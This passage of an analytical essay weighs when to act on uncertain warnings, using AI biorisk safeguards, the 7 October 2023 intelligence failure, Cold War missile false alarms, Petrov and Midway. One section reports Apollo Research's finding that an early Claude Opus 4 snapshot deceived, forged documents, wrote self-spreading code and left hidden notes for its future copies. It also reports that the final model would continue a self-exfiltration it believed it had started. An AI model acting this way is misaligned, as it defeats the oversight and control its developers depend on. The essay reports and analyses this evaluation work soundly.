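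Anthropic did not know how success on such tests translated into real-world danger. Most experts it surveyed thought hands-on laboratory skill was important, but some thought its importance as a barrier was overstated. A written plan tests very little of that skill. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, Ho and Berg asked how the company had reached its conclusion and what such evaluations can show.

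In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said the company was not certain the model posed a severe risk but had not ruled it out. Anthropic gave more weight to the harm it could not rule out than to the harm it thought most likely, as Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule does with the top of the range.

Anthropic's response was closer to the middle row of the table than to the last. It released the model with classifiers, separate AI models that read users' questions and Claude's answers and block a narrow range of material about biological weapons. It paid outsiders to find ways around the classifiers. It also used more than 100 security controls to prevent theft of the model, including limits on how fast data could leave its systems. The classifiers used extra computing power and would sometimes block legitimate questions.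 Vetted organisations could apply for exemptions, and Anthropic said it might remove the safeguards if further study showed they were unnecessary. In a later account, Anthropic still called the step "a precautionary decision".

OpenAI made the same kind of decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run programs for its user. At release, the company said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, which was OpenAI's threshold for "High" capability. It treated the agent as High anyway, trained it to refuse more requests and added monitors to check conversations about biology. A month later, OpenAI took the same precaution with the reasoning model in GPT-5, again without definitive evidence. Companies can therefore release new models before anyone has resolved the doubt about older ones.

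### A warning about a version nobody released

Anthropic also asked Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, to test an early snapshot of Opus 4 (a copy saved partway through training) for sabotage and deception. Apollo found that the snapshot deceived strategically more often than any other leading model it had studied. In some tests, the snapshot tried to write self-spreading programs, forged legal documents and left hidden notes for future copies of itself. Apollo thought that these attempts would probably not have worked in practice and that the snapshot was not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. But because the snapshot schemed so often when deception was useful, Apollo advised Anthropic not to deploy it, even inside the company.

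Anthropic largely agreed with the findings, which matched its own observations, and called the increase over Claude 3.7 Sonnet "highly concerning". It said most of the behaviour occurred because the snapshot followed harmful instructions far too readily, a fault the company later reduced. It also noted that most of the tests included an instruction to pursue a goal "at any cost", and none used the sort of instructions an ordinary assistant receives.

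The system card says that Anthropic had no results from the same tests on the final model. The company relied on its own similar scenarios, which led it to believe that the final model behaved roughly like others already in use. This is evidence, but it depends on Anthropic's explanation of the fault being correct and its tests being a fair substitute for Apollo's. The system card also says that training did not remove every problem, since the final model would usually continue an escape from the company's servers if it believed it had already begun one.

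Apollo's report was still evidence about the final model, since the two versions shared most of their training. How much it should have worried Anthropic depended on how well the later changes had worked. Anthropic could have reduced this uncertainty by asking Apollo to repeat the tests on the final version. The system card does not explain why it doesn't include those results.

Anthropic therefore kept safeguards against the biological risk until it could show that they were unnecessary, but released the model despite the doubt about deception once its own indirect evidence had satisfied it. This difference is partly defensible, because Apollo did not think the snapshot could cause a catastrophe and Anthropic believed its security would prevent an escape. But someone who read only Apollo's advice would have thought the released model worse than it probably was, and Anthropic's assurance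 alone gave readers no way to check it against Apollo's tests.

### The biology trial of 2025

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, February 2026) reported the first large experiment on whether AI models help novices in a real laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Opus 4 without its safety classifiers. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to work on tasks that together resembled the steps for producing a virus, though the virus they used was harmless.

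Four people with AI models (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, the study's main outcome, compared with five without (6.6%). The AI group did better on growing cells, at 69% to 55%, though the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. It also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. A combined analysis, which Hong and colleagues designed after seeing how few people had finished, estimated that AI help multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the evidence is consistent with AI help moderately reducing the chance of success, having no effect or more than doubling it.

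The null result is only weak evidence against a doubling of the odds of success, so it does not show that the precautions of 2025 were unnecessary. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI models and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling, and so about a 64% chance of missing one. If AI models had no effect, the chance of a null result would be about 95%. The likelihood ratio for a doubling is therefore about 0.67, which would lower a 50% probability only to 40%.

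The trial also tested typical novices, whereas the precautions were meant for unusually determined ones. Participants had four hours of training in using AI models, could not study outside the sessions, and often failed to get accurate answers from the models. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case. A company can learn more from it about the middle of its range than about the top, which had worried Anthropic.

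The trial does not support the precautions either. Nine people finished the central tasks, and the AI group did slightly worse. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, which suggests that novices may learn laboratory technique better by watching someone than by reading instructions. The outcome is also some evidence that written tests exaggerate the danger. Anthropic's planning exercise gave a ratio of 2.53. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27% of the AI group would finish the central tasks, compared with 12% of the other group. But the planning ratio compares average marks for written plans, while the trial's ratio compares how many people succeeded, so the difference between the two ratios doesn't measure the exaggeration.

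Whether Anthropic was right to act in May 2025 depends on what the company knew then and how much the safeguards burdened it and its users, so even a much larger trial could not have settled the question. The trial is more useful for deciding whether to keep the safeguards, though the models it used are now more than a year old.

### The evidence dilemma

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) calls the general problem the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks is slow to appear and hard to assess. Governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act too early, or leave society exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data. The nations at the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park commissioned the report, and more than 100 experts contributed to it. The report makes no specific policy recommendations,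 according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

The timing of the biology trial supports early action. The trial began about a month after Anthropic released Opus 4, and the results appeared nine months after the release. A company that had waited for them would have left the model without the stronger safeguards all that time, and would still not have had an answer. Safeguards also take time to prepare, because engineers have to build them, have people attack them, and repair what fails. If a model helps someone make a biological weapon, no later correction can undo the harm.

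The same trial also supports waiting. If novices fail mainly because they lack practical skill, blocking written answers may achieve little, and the effort might do more good on other safeguards, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA. Early rules can fix attention on whichever danger was easiest to test. They also burden people who have done nothing wrong, such as biologists whose questions a classifier blocks. Once a company has built a department around a safeguard, or a legislature has passed a law, the people responsible have reasons to keep it whatever the evidence later shows.

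Both arguments are sound, but how much weight each deserves depends on how easily a measure can be reversed. A company can switch off a classifier in a day, so it can reasonably start using one on weak evidence. A law that requires every developer to use the same classifier is much harder to reverse and needs stronger evidence. Anthropic's safeguards were reversible, and the company said that it "may" remove them if it found that Opus 4 was below the threshold. But it did not set a date for finding out, and without one, a provisional safeguard can become permanent because nobody has finished ruling out the danger.

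## What acting costs beyond the response: exposed sources, provocation and false alarms

A government that acts on a secret warning often risks exposing a spy and frightening a rival army. Anthropic could switch on its safeguards without either risk. If the threat turns out not to exist, officials may also take the next warning less seriously. The simple threshold, C/(eL), leaves out these risks because it includes only the cost of the response itself.

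In the earlier example, a response cost 5 and prevented 80% of a loss of 100, which gave a threshold of 6.25%. Suppose the response also has a 20% chance of exposing a source worth 15. That adds an expected loss of 3, whether or not the threat is real.

The other two losses arise only if the threat is not real. A visible mobilisation might start a conflict that the other side had not planned. If the chance of this is 5% and the conflict would do 100 in damage, the expected loss is 5. A false alarm might also make officials 4 percentage points less likely to respond to the next real threat. Responding to that threat would prevent 80 in damage but lose 5, a net benefit of 75, so the expected loss is 4% of 75, or 3.

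Let s be the expected loss from exposing the source, k the loss from provocation and f the loss from weakening the next warning. Responding is better than doing nothing when

C + s + (1 − p)(k + f) < peL

which simplifies to

p > (C + s + k + f)/(eL + k + f)

| Costs included | Action threshold |
|---|---|
| The response alone | 6.25% |
| With the exposed source | 10% |
| With provocation | 11.8% |
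| With a weaker next warning | 9.6% |
| With all three | 18.2% |

An official who puts the threat at 17% should respond if he counts only the burden of the response itself, but should hold back if he also counts the risks of exposing sources, provoking the adversary and raising a false alarm.

### The night of 6–7 October 2023

Hamas, the armed group that ruled the Gaza Strip, attacked southern Israel at 6:29 a.m. on 7 October 2023. The attackers killed nearly 1,200 people and took 251 hostage. The night before, Israeli intelligence had detected phones with Israeli SIM cards being switched on in Gaza.

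Hamas had bought the SIM cards so that its men could call one another and broadcast video from inside Israel. The Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, could not trace a card until someone switched it on, but then detected it immediately, according to JNS's *How Israel's brightest minds failed to sound the alarm*. The agency thought the cards were meant for a small raid by perhaps 10 to 20 men at two or three points on the fence.

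The cards had come on before, including at Passover 2022, with no attack following, and Israeli officers took those episodes for drills. Michigan Public's *What went wrong?* (2025), a report on the Shin Bet's published findings, puts the number this time at 45, activated gradually from the evening of 5 October. Agents dismissed them because a similar number had come on in the same period a year earlier. *The errors didn't begin on Oct. 7* (Ilnai, 2024) instead describes far more cards than on earlier occasions, spread over a wider area. If the Shin Bet's comparison is right, the cards alone had a likelihood ratio close to 1, like the Egyptian exercises before 1973, but they were stronger evidence than the agents thought if Ilnai is right.

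Southern Command, the army headquarters responsible for Gaza, heard about the cards at nine in the evening, according to The Jerusalem Post's timeline of the army's investigation. Until 11:30, intelligence officers reassured commanders that this had happened many times before. At midnight the head of the command, Major General Yaron Finkelman, discussed three explanations with his intelligence officer: a drill, a fairly minor attack, or a raid by at most a few dozen men. They planned a fuller assessment for ten the next morning.

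Fabian's *IDF identified Deif, other top Hamas commanders entering tunnels* reports that around midnight the army learned that Hamas had activated the emergency command centre of its military chief, Muhammad Deif. Hamas also uncovered rocket-launching shafts, and its anti-tank units were moving. The army diverted a drone from the West Bank to see whether Deif was at the command centre, but could not confirm that he was. Officers had an innocent explanation for each sign. Ynetnews' *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion* reports that they thought Hamas feared an Israeli assassination, because details of a cabinet meeting on the subject had leaked.

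At 1:00 the Shin Bet reported that Hamas was making emergency preparations but also showing restraint, and judged that Hamas did not want to escalate. At 2:30 Finkelman moved the morning's assessment forward to 3:00.

His intelligence officer had a list of signs to expect before a raid. The main one was that the phones of the Nukhba, Hamas's commando force, would drop off the network as the men went down into tunnels near the fence. Ilnai's 2024 article reports that the phones stayed on the network, which reassured Southern Command. But the ordinary fighters got their orders only at about four, during prayers, and then attacked above ground, so at three o'clock their phones would have looked the same whether or not an attack was coming. The officers couldn't know this, but their list depended on a single guess about how a raid would begin.

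At 3:03 the Shin Bet warned the army, the National Security Council and the police that Hamas's communications network was active in several brigades. It added that details were lacking, but that the signs together "may point to an offensive action", as translated in JNS's *Shin Bet dismissed Hamas SIM card warning hours before Oct. 7*. The police received the warning four hours late because a computer update had disrupted their system, according to Observador's *Polícia israelita recebeu aviso dos serviços secretos com quatro horas de atraso* (2025), which cites the newspaper Haaretz.

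Ilnai (2026) reports in *The secret mechanism that left the IDF asleep on Oct. 7* that the chief of staff, Lieutenant General Herzi Halevi, got a call at home at 3:20 from his bureau chief, who said that all the intelligence officials thought Hamas was in its normal routine. Halevi asked to speak to Finkelman, and while he waited he wrote at the top of a page, "Do not think this is nothing." He listed two worries, a landing at Zikim Beach and a tunnel that Hamas had dug into Israel from southern Gaza, but did not imagine a mass invasion.

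The call began at 3:30 and lasted about half an hour. Finkelman said everyone agreed that the chance of an attack in the coming hours was almost zero. He also said his command had been acting cautiously to avoid exposing the SIM cards as a source or causing Hamas to miscalculate. Halevi approved an extra drone, asked for ground forces at the beach by daybreak and at the tunnel, and left decisions about other reinforcements to Finkelman. Halevi said that if anything happened, it would be in the morning.

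Most of the other orders that night limited what the army could do to prepare. Major General Oded Basiuk, the head of operations, told the army to prepare as cautiously as possible to protect the sources. His deputy had called a senior air force officer at 3:30 and told him to do nothing conspicuous. The officer went back to sleep and woke to the sirens. Israel National News, citing Channel 12's report on a later army investigation, describes a general directive to raise readiness without moving tanks or scrambling aircraft, to avoid provoking a response.

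The army did not send even the few reinforcements Halevi had requested. Nobody sent a ground force to the tunnel. After finding that a squad of soldiers already went to Zikim Beach every morning, Finkelman sent no more. Nineteen people died there. The commander of the Gaza Division, Brigadier General Avi Rosenfeld, did obtain a small naval boat for the beach and told his brigades to keep their patrols away from the fence in the morning. Finkelman recalled brigade commanders from leave but, on Rosenfeld's advice, not the battalion commanders below them.

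The Shin Bet also sent a counterterrorism team south. According to JNS's *What happened to the Shin Bet on Oct. 7?*, the team's police commander got the call at about five and told his men to bring sleeping bags. The Shin Bet says in its findings that the team went to prepare for a possible infiltration, but Fabian reports that its task was unrelated to infiltration.

### Conflicting accounts and unnamed sources

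These accounts differ on other points. According to Israel Hayom's *Revealed the IDF chief's key decision at 4 a.m. after unusual intelligence* (2024), the army learned of the cards at around midnight, not nine. The broadcaster Kan gave the time as 2:45, according to World Israel News' *Shin Bet dismissed Hamas SIM card warning hours before Oct. 7*. These times could refer to different reports, since the cards came on in waves. Israel Hayom's *Hundreds of Gaza cellphones switched SIM cards hours before Oct. 7 attack* (2024) reported potentially hundreds of phones, far more than the Shin Bet's later figure of 45. The Jerusalem Post reported that Halevi's bureau chief woke him between two and three, and that the call with Finkelman was at four.

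News reports differ on what happened to an attack helicopter in the north. Ynetnews' *Hamas used emoji code ahead of Oct. 7 attack, report reveals* says the air force moved it to a base about 20 minutes from Gaza. The Jerusalem Post says officers decided to move an aircraft there only around eight, after the attack had begun. Israel National News says somebody reversed the order to move the helicopter.

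Ilnai's account of Halevi's note and calls comes from people he does not name, including some from Halevi's office. A former senior officer, also unnamed, told him that Halevi used the protection of sources to keep every decision to himself. Nobody has corroborated this, and others who know Halevi told Ilnai that his concern for sources was genuine.

Another uncertain claim concerns a collection system run by Unit 8200, the army's signals-intelligence unit. Sada El-Balad's *ليلة العمى*, an Arabic summary of an Israeli newspaper investigation, says that officers discovered at about 11:22 p.m. that the system was down, and that it didn't come back until 5:30. Only some commanders knew. According to JNS's *Critical IDF intel systems were down on morning of Oct. 7*, a former intelligence official told Channel 12 that the system would very likely have produced dramatic information. That official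 is also unnamed, and nobody can check what the system would have picked up. But any commander who didn't know about the fault and was reassured by the lack of information from the system was mistaken about the selection rule.

### How much the fear of exposure mattered

If officers really put the chance of an attack near zero, they probably would not have mobilised fully even without the fear of exposing a source. That fear may still have mattered for small precautions. If the risk of exposure is the same for any response, it most raises the probability of attack needed to justify a response that has few other drawbacks.

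Suppose an attack would cause a loss of 100, and waking the soldiers in their bases would prevent 20% of that loss but cause a loss of 0.1 itself. Waking them is worthwhile if the probability of an attack is above 0.1/20, or 0.5%, so a commander who thinks an attack is only 1% likely should wake them. If he believes that waking them would also add an expected loss of 3 by exposing a source, the threshold rises to 3.1/20, or 15.5%, and he should let them sleep.

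So it matters whether a precaution would have exposed anything. According to Ynetnews, the army's investigation concluded that the army could have raised readiness without compromising its sources. The investigators knew how the night had ended, but this finding seems less open to hindsight bias than most, because Hamas would have had difficulty seeing from Gaza whether soldiers were awake indoors or whether somebody had briefed the commander of the air force. The Gaza Division had 671 soldiers on duty for the holiday, and 157 of them died in the fighting.

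Protecting the source also meant that few people saw all the evidence. The investigation found that a single authority that had seen it all would probably have issued an alert. In Fabian's more modest account, senior officers might have prepared for a limited attack but not for a war. Even that preparation could have put more troops near the fence by morning.

### What a source is for

The officers had good reasons to value their sources. Ilnai's 2026 article describes an earlier warning that Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, was about to fire rockets at northern Israel. A divisional intelligence officer texted local security coordinators. Hezbollah, which could intercept text messages, realised that the Israelis were listening to one of its channels and shut it down, so the channel could provide no further warnings.

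Delaying a response to keep it hidden can also let an attacker through. In March 2023 Israel received an intelligence warning that two Hezbollah men would cross the border. Halevi ordered ambushes along the fence, but only after dark, so that Hezbollah would not see the soldiers arrive. One man crossed at last light, moments before the soldiers were in position. Northern Command was also slow to set up the roadblocks Halevi wanted further south. The next morning the man set off a bomb at Megiddo Junction that seriously wounded one person.

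Israel had faced a version of this problem in 1973. Zeira declined to use military intelligence's "special means" of collection in Egypt before the war because he feared that the Egyptians would discover them. Colonel Yoel Porat, who commanded the unit that later became Unit 8200, told the Agranat Commission that he had pressed Zeira to approve their use. Ilnai quotes the commission as saying that "the existence of the sources is not an end in itself". The commission held that sources lose all their value if fear of losing them prevents their use when they are needed, and called such a lapse a serious professional failure.

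The Israeli historian Uri Bar-Joseph argued in 2013 that the decision did further harm because Dayan and Elazar believed the special means were working. If so, they were reassured by the lack of warnings from equipment that was switched off.

The commission's principle is sound, but it includes no test for when the moment of need has come. A source is worth the future losses it can help prevent. It prevents none if nobody acts on its information, but acting openly on every weak sign risks losing it to a false alarm. The SIM cards were an unusually easy case in one respect. Their main use was to warn of a Nukhba raid, so if a raid was coming that night, most of their value was in warning of it. Exposing them would therefore have been a large loss only if the warning was false. According to Ilnai, the army has never written a doctrine for weighing such losses, and senior intelligence chiefs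 decide each case themselves.

### The Zimmermann telegram, 1917

An intelligence service can sometimes act on a warning and hide its source. On 16 January 1917 Arthur Zimmermann, the German foreign secretary, sent his ambassador in Washington a coded telegram to pass on to the German minister in Mexico. It travelled over an American diplomatic cable, which Washington let Berlin use in the hope of peace talks. Britain was secretly intercepting the traffic. The telegram used a new code that Room 40, the Admiralty's codebreaking section, had only partly reconstructed.

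By the next day Nigel de Grey and Dillwyn Knox could read enough to see that Germany would begin unrestricted submarine warfare on 1 February and would offer Mexico an alliance if the United States entered the war. They could not yet read the promise to help Mexico recover Texas, New Mexico and Arizona.

Captain Reginald Hall, the head of naval intelligence, wanted the Americans to see the telegram. But Germany would change its codes if it learned that Britain had read the message, and the Americans would want to know why Britain was reading messages on their cable. Hall kept the text even from the Foreign Office until 5 February. Meanwhile, he reasoned that the German ambassador in Washington must have forwarded the message to Mexico by commercial telegraph, probably in an older code because the legation there lacked the new one. A British agent obtained that copy in Mexico City.

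Room 40 knew the older code well, so the second copy supplied the missing passage. It also provided a cover story, because its date and heading differed from those of the Berlin version and anyone who compared them would suspect a leak in Mexico. Britain gave the text to the American ambassador on 23 February, and American newspapers printed it on 1 March. Two days later Zimmermann admitted that it was genuine. The United States declared war on 6 April, though historians disagree about how much the telegram contributed. The Germans looked for a traitor and continued to trust their codes.

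Hall could wait five weeks because no Mexican attack was imminent and he had a second route to the same text. British commanders in the Second World War sometimes created a second apparent source by sending a reconnaissance aircraft over a convoy they had already located from decrypted messages, so that the enemy would blame the aircraft. The drone over Deif's command centre might have served the same purpose if it had seen anything. But on the night of 6 October the army had only hours, and no second source that could settle whether an attack was coming.

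### What false alarms do to the next warning

Earlier in 2023 Rosenfeld had responded to a warning of an imminent attack from Gaza by putting his whole sector on high alert. Commandos lay in ambush and helicopters hovered nearby, but no attack came. A few months later, on the night of 6 October, he did not raise the alert. Ilnai suggests that he relied on reassuring assessments from military intelligence and the Shin Bet, not that the first alarm had made him reluctant. Many people say the alert of May 1973 had that effect on Israel's leaders. The earlier deployment in 2023 may also have scared off a real attack, in which case the alarm was not false.

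Some loss of trust after a false alarm is reasonable. Suppose an official thinks a new warning source is equally likely to be a good one, whose alarms are right 90% of the time, or a poor one, whose alarms are right 10% of the time. He should give its first alarm a 50% chance of being right. If that alarm proves false, the chance that the source is good falls to 10%, and he should give the next alarm only an 18% chance. But if he already knows that the source is right about one time in six, another false alarm gives him no reason to respond differently to the next one.

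The classic experiments on false alarms are in *Cry Wolf* (1984), by the Israeli psychologist Shlomo Breznitz. He told volunteers that they would receive a painful electric shock after a wait, cancelled it, and then threatened them again. Their heart rates and other physical signs of fear rose less at the second threat, which Breznitz called the false alarm effect. However, he measured fear, and people who are less frightened may still take shelter.

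The best-known evidence on false alarms in real disasters is a 2009 study of tornadoes in the United States between 1986 and 2004, by the American economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter. For each area, they calculated the false-alarm ratio, which is the share of tornado warnings not followed by a tornado. They compared casualties across areas, allowing for other influences on them. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12–29% higher and expected injuries were 14–32% higher. They found an increase under every definition of area and period they used, though its size varied. They did not observe how people responded to warnings, so some other difference between the areas could explain part of the result.

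Surveys of how people respond have given mixed results:

- Joseph Trainor and colleagues (2015) found that people in American counties with higher false-alarm ratios were less likely to take protective action, although people's impressions of the ratio did not match the real one.
- Joseph Ripberger and colleagues (2015) found that people who thought their warnings inaccurate trusted the weather service less, and that those with less trust were less likely to say they would take protective action. These impressions partly reflected the real record.
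- JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Liu and Michael Egnoto (2019) surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States. The real ratio in a county did not predict whether residents took protective action, and people who thought false alarms were common were more likely to do so.

Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter studied a simpler case in 1998. South Carolina had ordered evacuations for two hurricanes in the summer of 1996, and both came ashore in North Carolina. The first false alarm did little to stop residents from leaving for the second hurricane. In a 2000 review of warning research, John Sorensen concluded that false alarms need not reduce later responses if people understand why they happened. This is fairly easy with hurricanes, because everyone can see on television that the storm was real and turned away. People seldom get such an explanation when a secret warning about an enemy's intentions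 turns out to be a false alarm.

Operators who deal with alarms all day learn the false-alarm rate from experience. James Bliss, Richard Gilson and John Deaton (1995) gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted them with alarms that were genuine 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the alarm's reliability, answering roughly a quarter of the alarms when a quarter were genuine.

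Matching is usually a poor strategy. If a quarter of the alarms are genuine and the threshold for responding is 6.25%, the operator should answer all of them. With the costs in the earlier example, answering 100 such alarms costs 500 and saves 2,000, for a net gain of 1,500. An operator who answers 25 at random catches about six of the 25 real threats and gains only 375. The students had a partial excuse, because every response took attention away from their main task.

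False alarms do not always lead professionals to ignore genuine warnings. Christopher Wickens and colleagues (2009) examined 495 alerts that warned American air traffic controllers of possible collisions and found that 45% were false. Centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no sign that controllers ignored genuine ones or responded to them late. Controllers had often begun to move the aircraft before the alert sounded. They could check the danger on their own screens, which a commander cannot do with a summary of secret intelligence.

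Hospital staff have more alarms and less time to check each one. Christopher Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed nurses in a children's hospital and found that they responded more slowly after a run of alarms that had needed no action. In a 2016 systematic review, Christine Paine and colleagues found that the share of monitor alarms that needed action ranged from less than 1% to 36%, depending on the hospital unit. Wickens and Stephen Dixon pooled 20 studies of imperfect automatic aids in 2007 and estimated that people did worse with an aid than without one if it was less than about 70% reliable. That estimate comes mostly from people who were doing other tasks at the same time, so it is not a general standard for warnings.

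A forecaster can reduce the effect by saying how likely the threat is. In a 2015 experiment, Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn asked people to decide each night whether to salt a town's roads, using advice that sometimes gave false alarms. Lowering the false-alarm rate slightly made no significant difference to whether people followed the advice, and a very high or very low rate led to worse decisions. Adding the probability of freezing made people more likely to follow the advice and improved their decisions. In a 2022 review of research on weather forecasts, Ripberger and colleagues concluded that ordinary people can use probabilities if forecasters present them carefully.

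The loss from weakening the next warning, f in the threshold, is therefore probably above zero for many audiences, but no study gives a figure that an official could use. The loss may be small where warnings are frequent, because one more false alarm hardly changes the record. If a service has warned of invasion only twice in ten years, one mistake could do far more damage to its credibility.

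## Checking a warning and responding in steps

Officials can avoid some of these losses by checking a warning before they act, or by starting with a small step that loses little if the warning is false. Both methods take preparation. A second source can confirm the first only if someone has set it up beforehand, and a series of small steps can use up the time needed for a large one.

### Two sensors or two screens

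Suppose a satellite raises an alarm in 99% of missile attacks and on one in a thousand nights without an attack, which gives its alarm a likelihood ratio of 990. If the chance of an attack on any one night is one in a million, an alarm raises that chance to only about one in a thousand. If a second alarm comes from a radar that is just as reliable and whose errors are independent of the satellite's, the two ratios multiply to about 980,000, and an attack is about as likely as not. If the radar instead detects nothing when it should be able to detect the missiles, the chance falls to about one in 100,000.

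A second screen that repeats the satellite's data would light up after every alarm, true or false, so its likelihood ratio given the first alarm is 1. The chance of an attack stays at one in a thousand no matter how many such screens are added. Sources that are only partly independent can add almost as little information. If one in ten of the satellite's false alarms comes from a computer fault that also sets off the radar's alarm, the chance of an attack after both alarms is about 1%, not 50%. When a second source confirms the first, an official therefore needs to ask what besides the threat could have caused both reports.

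On 9 November 1979, American officers had to judge whether a warning of a mass Soviet attack was real. A test scenario of such an attack had entered the live computer system at NORAD, the American and Canadian air defence command in Colorado. The same attack appeared on screens at the Pentagon and at the headquarters of the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles. Wright (2015) explains in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that a local fault seemed unlikely because several command posts had the warning on their screens. But the screens showed the same attack only because one computer supplied them all.

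SAC and the Pentagon also received some data directly from the sensors. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979) forwarded an account of the incident by Harold Brown, the Secretary of Defense. Within a minute, officers had noticed anomalies that a real attack could not have produced. The satellites were working normally and had detected no launches. NORAD's screen showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles approaching, but the radars had picked up none. Even so, ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post without him aboard, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). By Brown's account, officers judged the alarm false in under six minutes, though a later National Security Archive summary gives eight. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that months of tests had failed to reproduce the exact fault.

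A different fault caused three more false alarms the following spring. To test its lines to the other command posts, NORAD constantly sent them a message in the same format as a real warning, but with zeros for the number of missiles. A faulty chip began replacing some of the zeros with 2s. The U.S. Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memorandum from Brown to President Carter, describes the results. On 28 May, SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and nobody acted. On 3 June, at about 2:26 a.m., it showed two submarine-launched missiles and soon afterwards 200. SAC telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of any missiles. Six minutes after the first display, SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles. After 12 minutes, the Pentagon's screen showed 200 missiles, and then 220 more that had apparently already landed.

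Two senators investigated. Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, found that all the command posts had recognised the data as false within minutes, for three reasons:

- No sensor had detected a missile.
- The numbers did not follow the sequence of a real attack.
- The command posts were seeing different numbers.

The third reason did not apply in November, when the false data were consistent everywhere. Disagreement between screens with a common source is good evidence of a fault, but their agreement is only weak evidence of an attack, because they can all show the same error.

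The incident still lasted about half an hour, and the alarm recurred on 6 June. Until then NORAD had been unable to see what it was sending to the other command posts, so engineers added a screen that showed it. They also changed the test message so it no longer looked like a warning. GAO, Congress's auditing agency, concluded in 1981 that the changes made after both incidents should prevent the same errors. But the officers' success in rejecting false alarms could not show whether they could have dealt with a real attack that began while they were still tracing false data, a question Hart and Goldwater raised.

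### Petrov's five missiles

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning satellite reported a missile launch in the United States, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the satellites' command centre south of Moscow. His crew checked the equipment and software and found nothing wrong. But operators also looked at the picture from the satellite's sensors and saw no missiles, according to *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025). Petrov decided in less than five minutes that the alarm was false.

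Forden, Podvig and Postol (2001), in *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*, think that sunlight reflecting off high clouds above a missile base in Montana had looked like the glare of rocket engines. Different clouds caught the light one after another, which would explain why the launches seemed to come in sequence. The five reports were much weaker evidence than five independent ones, because they all came from the same satellite looking at the same base in the same light. The following year, the Soviet Union apparently assigned another satellite to watch the missile fields from a very different angle, so that the sun could not mislead both at once.

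Petrov doubted the warning mainly because it showed only five missiles. He expected an American attack to involve hundreds, and thought nobody would start a war with five. If only one attack in a hundred would begin with so few, while most false alarms would show only a few, the small number alone divides the odds of an attack by nearly a hundred. The argument was good but not conclusive, because an attacker might have aimed a few missiles at the Soviet leadership first, or the satellite might have missed the rest.

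The ground radars could not have confirmed or ruled out an attack at once, because they detected warheads only as they rose above the horizon, perhaps 15 minutes before impact. The lack of a radar detection in the first few minutes was therefore almost no evidence about whether missiles were coming. A missing confirmation is evidence against a threat only once the second source has had time to detect it. In the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), Petrov recalled that 23 minutes passed before he knew that nothing had happened.

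He also told the BBC that he had thought the odds of an attack were even. In a 2004 interview in the Sun Journal, he said he had been nowhere near 100% sure, although he had firmly reported a false alarm. If he really thought an attack was as likely as not, he should have told his superiors. But he was recalling this decades later, and he may have feared what they would do with an uncertain answer.

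The BBC says Petrov kept the alarm from his superiors. In Podvig's account, the alarm went up the chain of command automatically and Petrov then reported that it was false. Podvig's version fits better with the other evidence, since Petrov remembered headquarters calling him for information. Podvig thinks higher command posts would probably have recognised the alarm as false without Petrov, and considers the danger "somewhat exaggerated". He also warns that there are almost no documents on Soviet incidents.

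### Water at Midway

Petrov could only compare what his instruments already showed, but in May 1942 American codebreakers found a way to get the Japanese to supply the missing evidence. Japanese messages pointed to an invasion of a place called "AF" by a fleet with four aircraft carriers. The codebreakers at Pearl Harbor thought this was Midway, an atoll about 1,200 miles to the northwest. According to Station Hypo's *How Codebreakers Helped Secure U.S. Victory in the Battle of Midway* (2025), they thought so because a Japanese aircraft had used the same letters in March when reporting the weather near the atoll. But not everyone was convinced, and Admiral Nimitz did not want to risk his carriers on an inference.

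Parker recounts in *Revisiting the Dispute over the Identification of "AF" as Midway* that the navy therefore told Midway to send Honolulu an urgent request for water. Midway sent it uncoded so that Japanese listeners could read it. The message gave serious damage to the distillation plant as the reason, according to a U.S. Department of Defense brochure. On 22 May an American listening unit in Melbourne issued its translation, quoted by the NSA, of a Japanese report to naval intelligence in Tokyo. The report repeated Midway's complaint and confirmed that AF was Midway. Nimitz began planning to place his carriers northeast of the atoll.

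The test was strong because a report of a water shortage at AF would have been very unlikely if AF were anywhere but Midway. Suppose Nimitz had thought it 80% likely that AF was Midway. If he was right, there was perhaps an even chance that the Japanese would repeat the complaint in a message the Americans could read. If he was wrong, the chance of such a report was perhaps one in a thousand. A report would then have raised the odds that AF was Midway from 4 to 1 to 2,000 to 1. Silence would have been only weak evidence against Midway, lowering the odds to about 2 to 1, because the Japanese might have missed the complaint or reported it in a way the Americans could not read.

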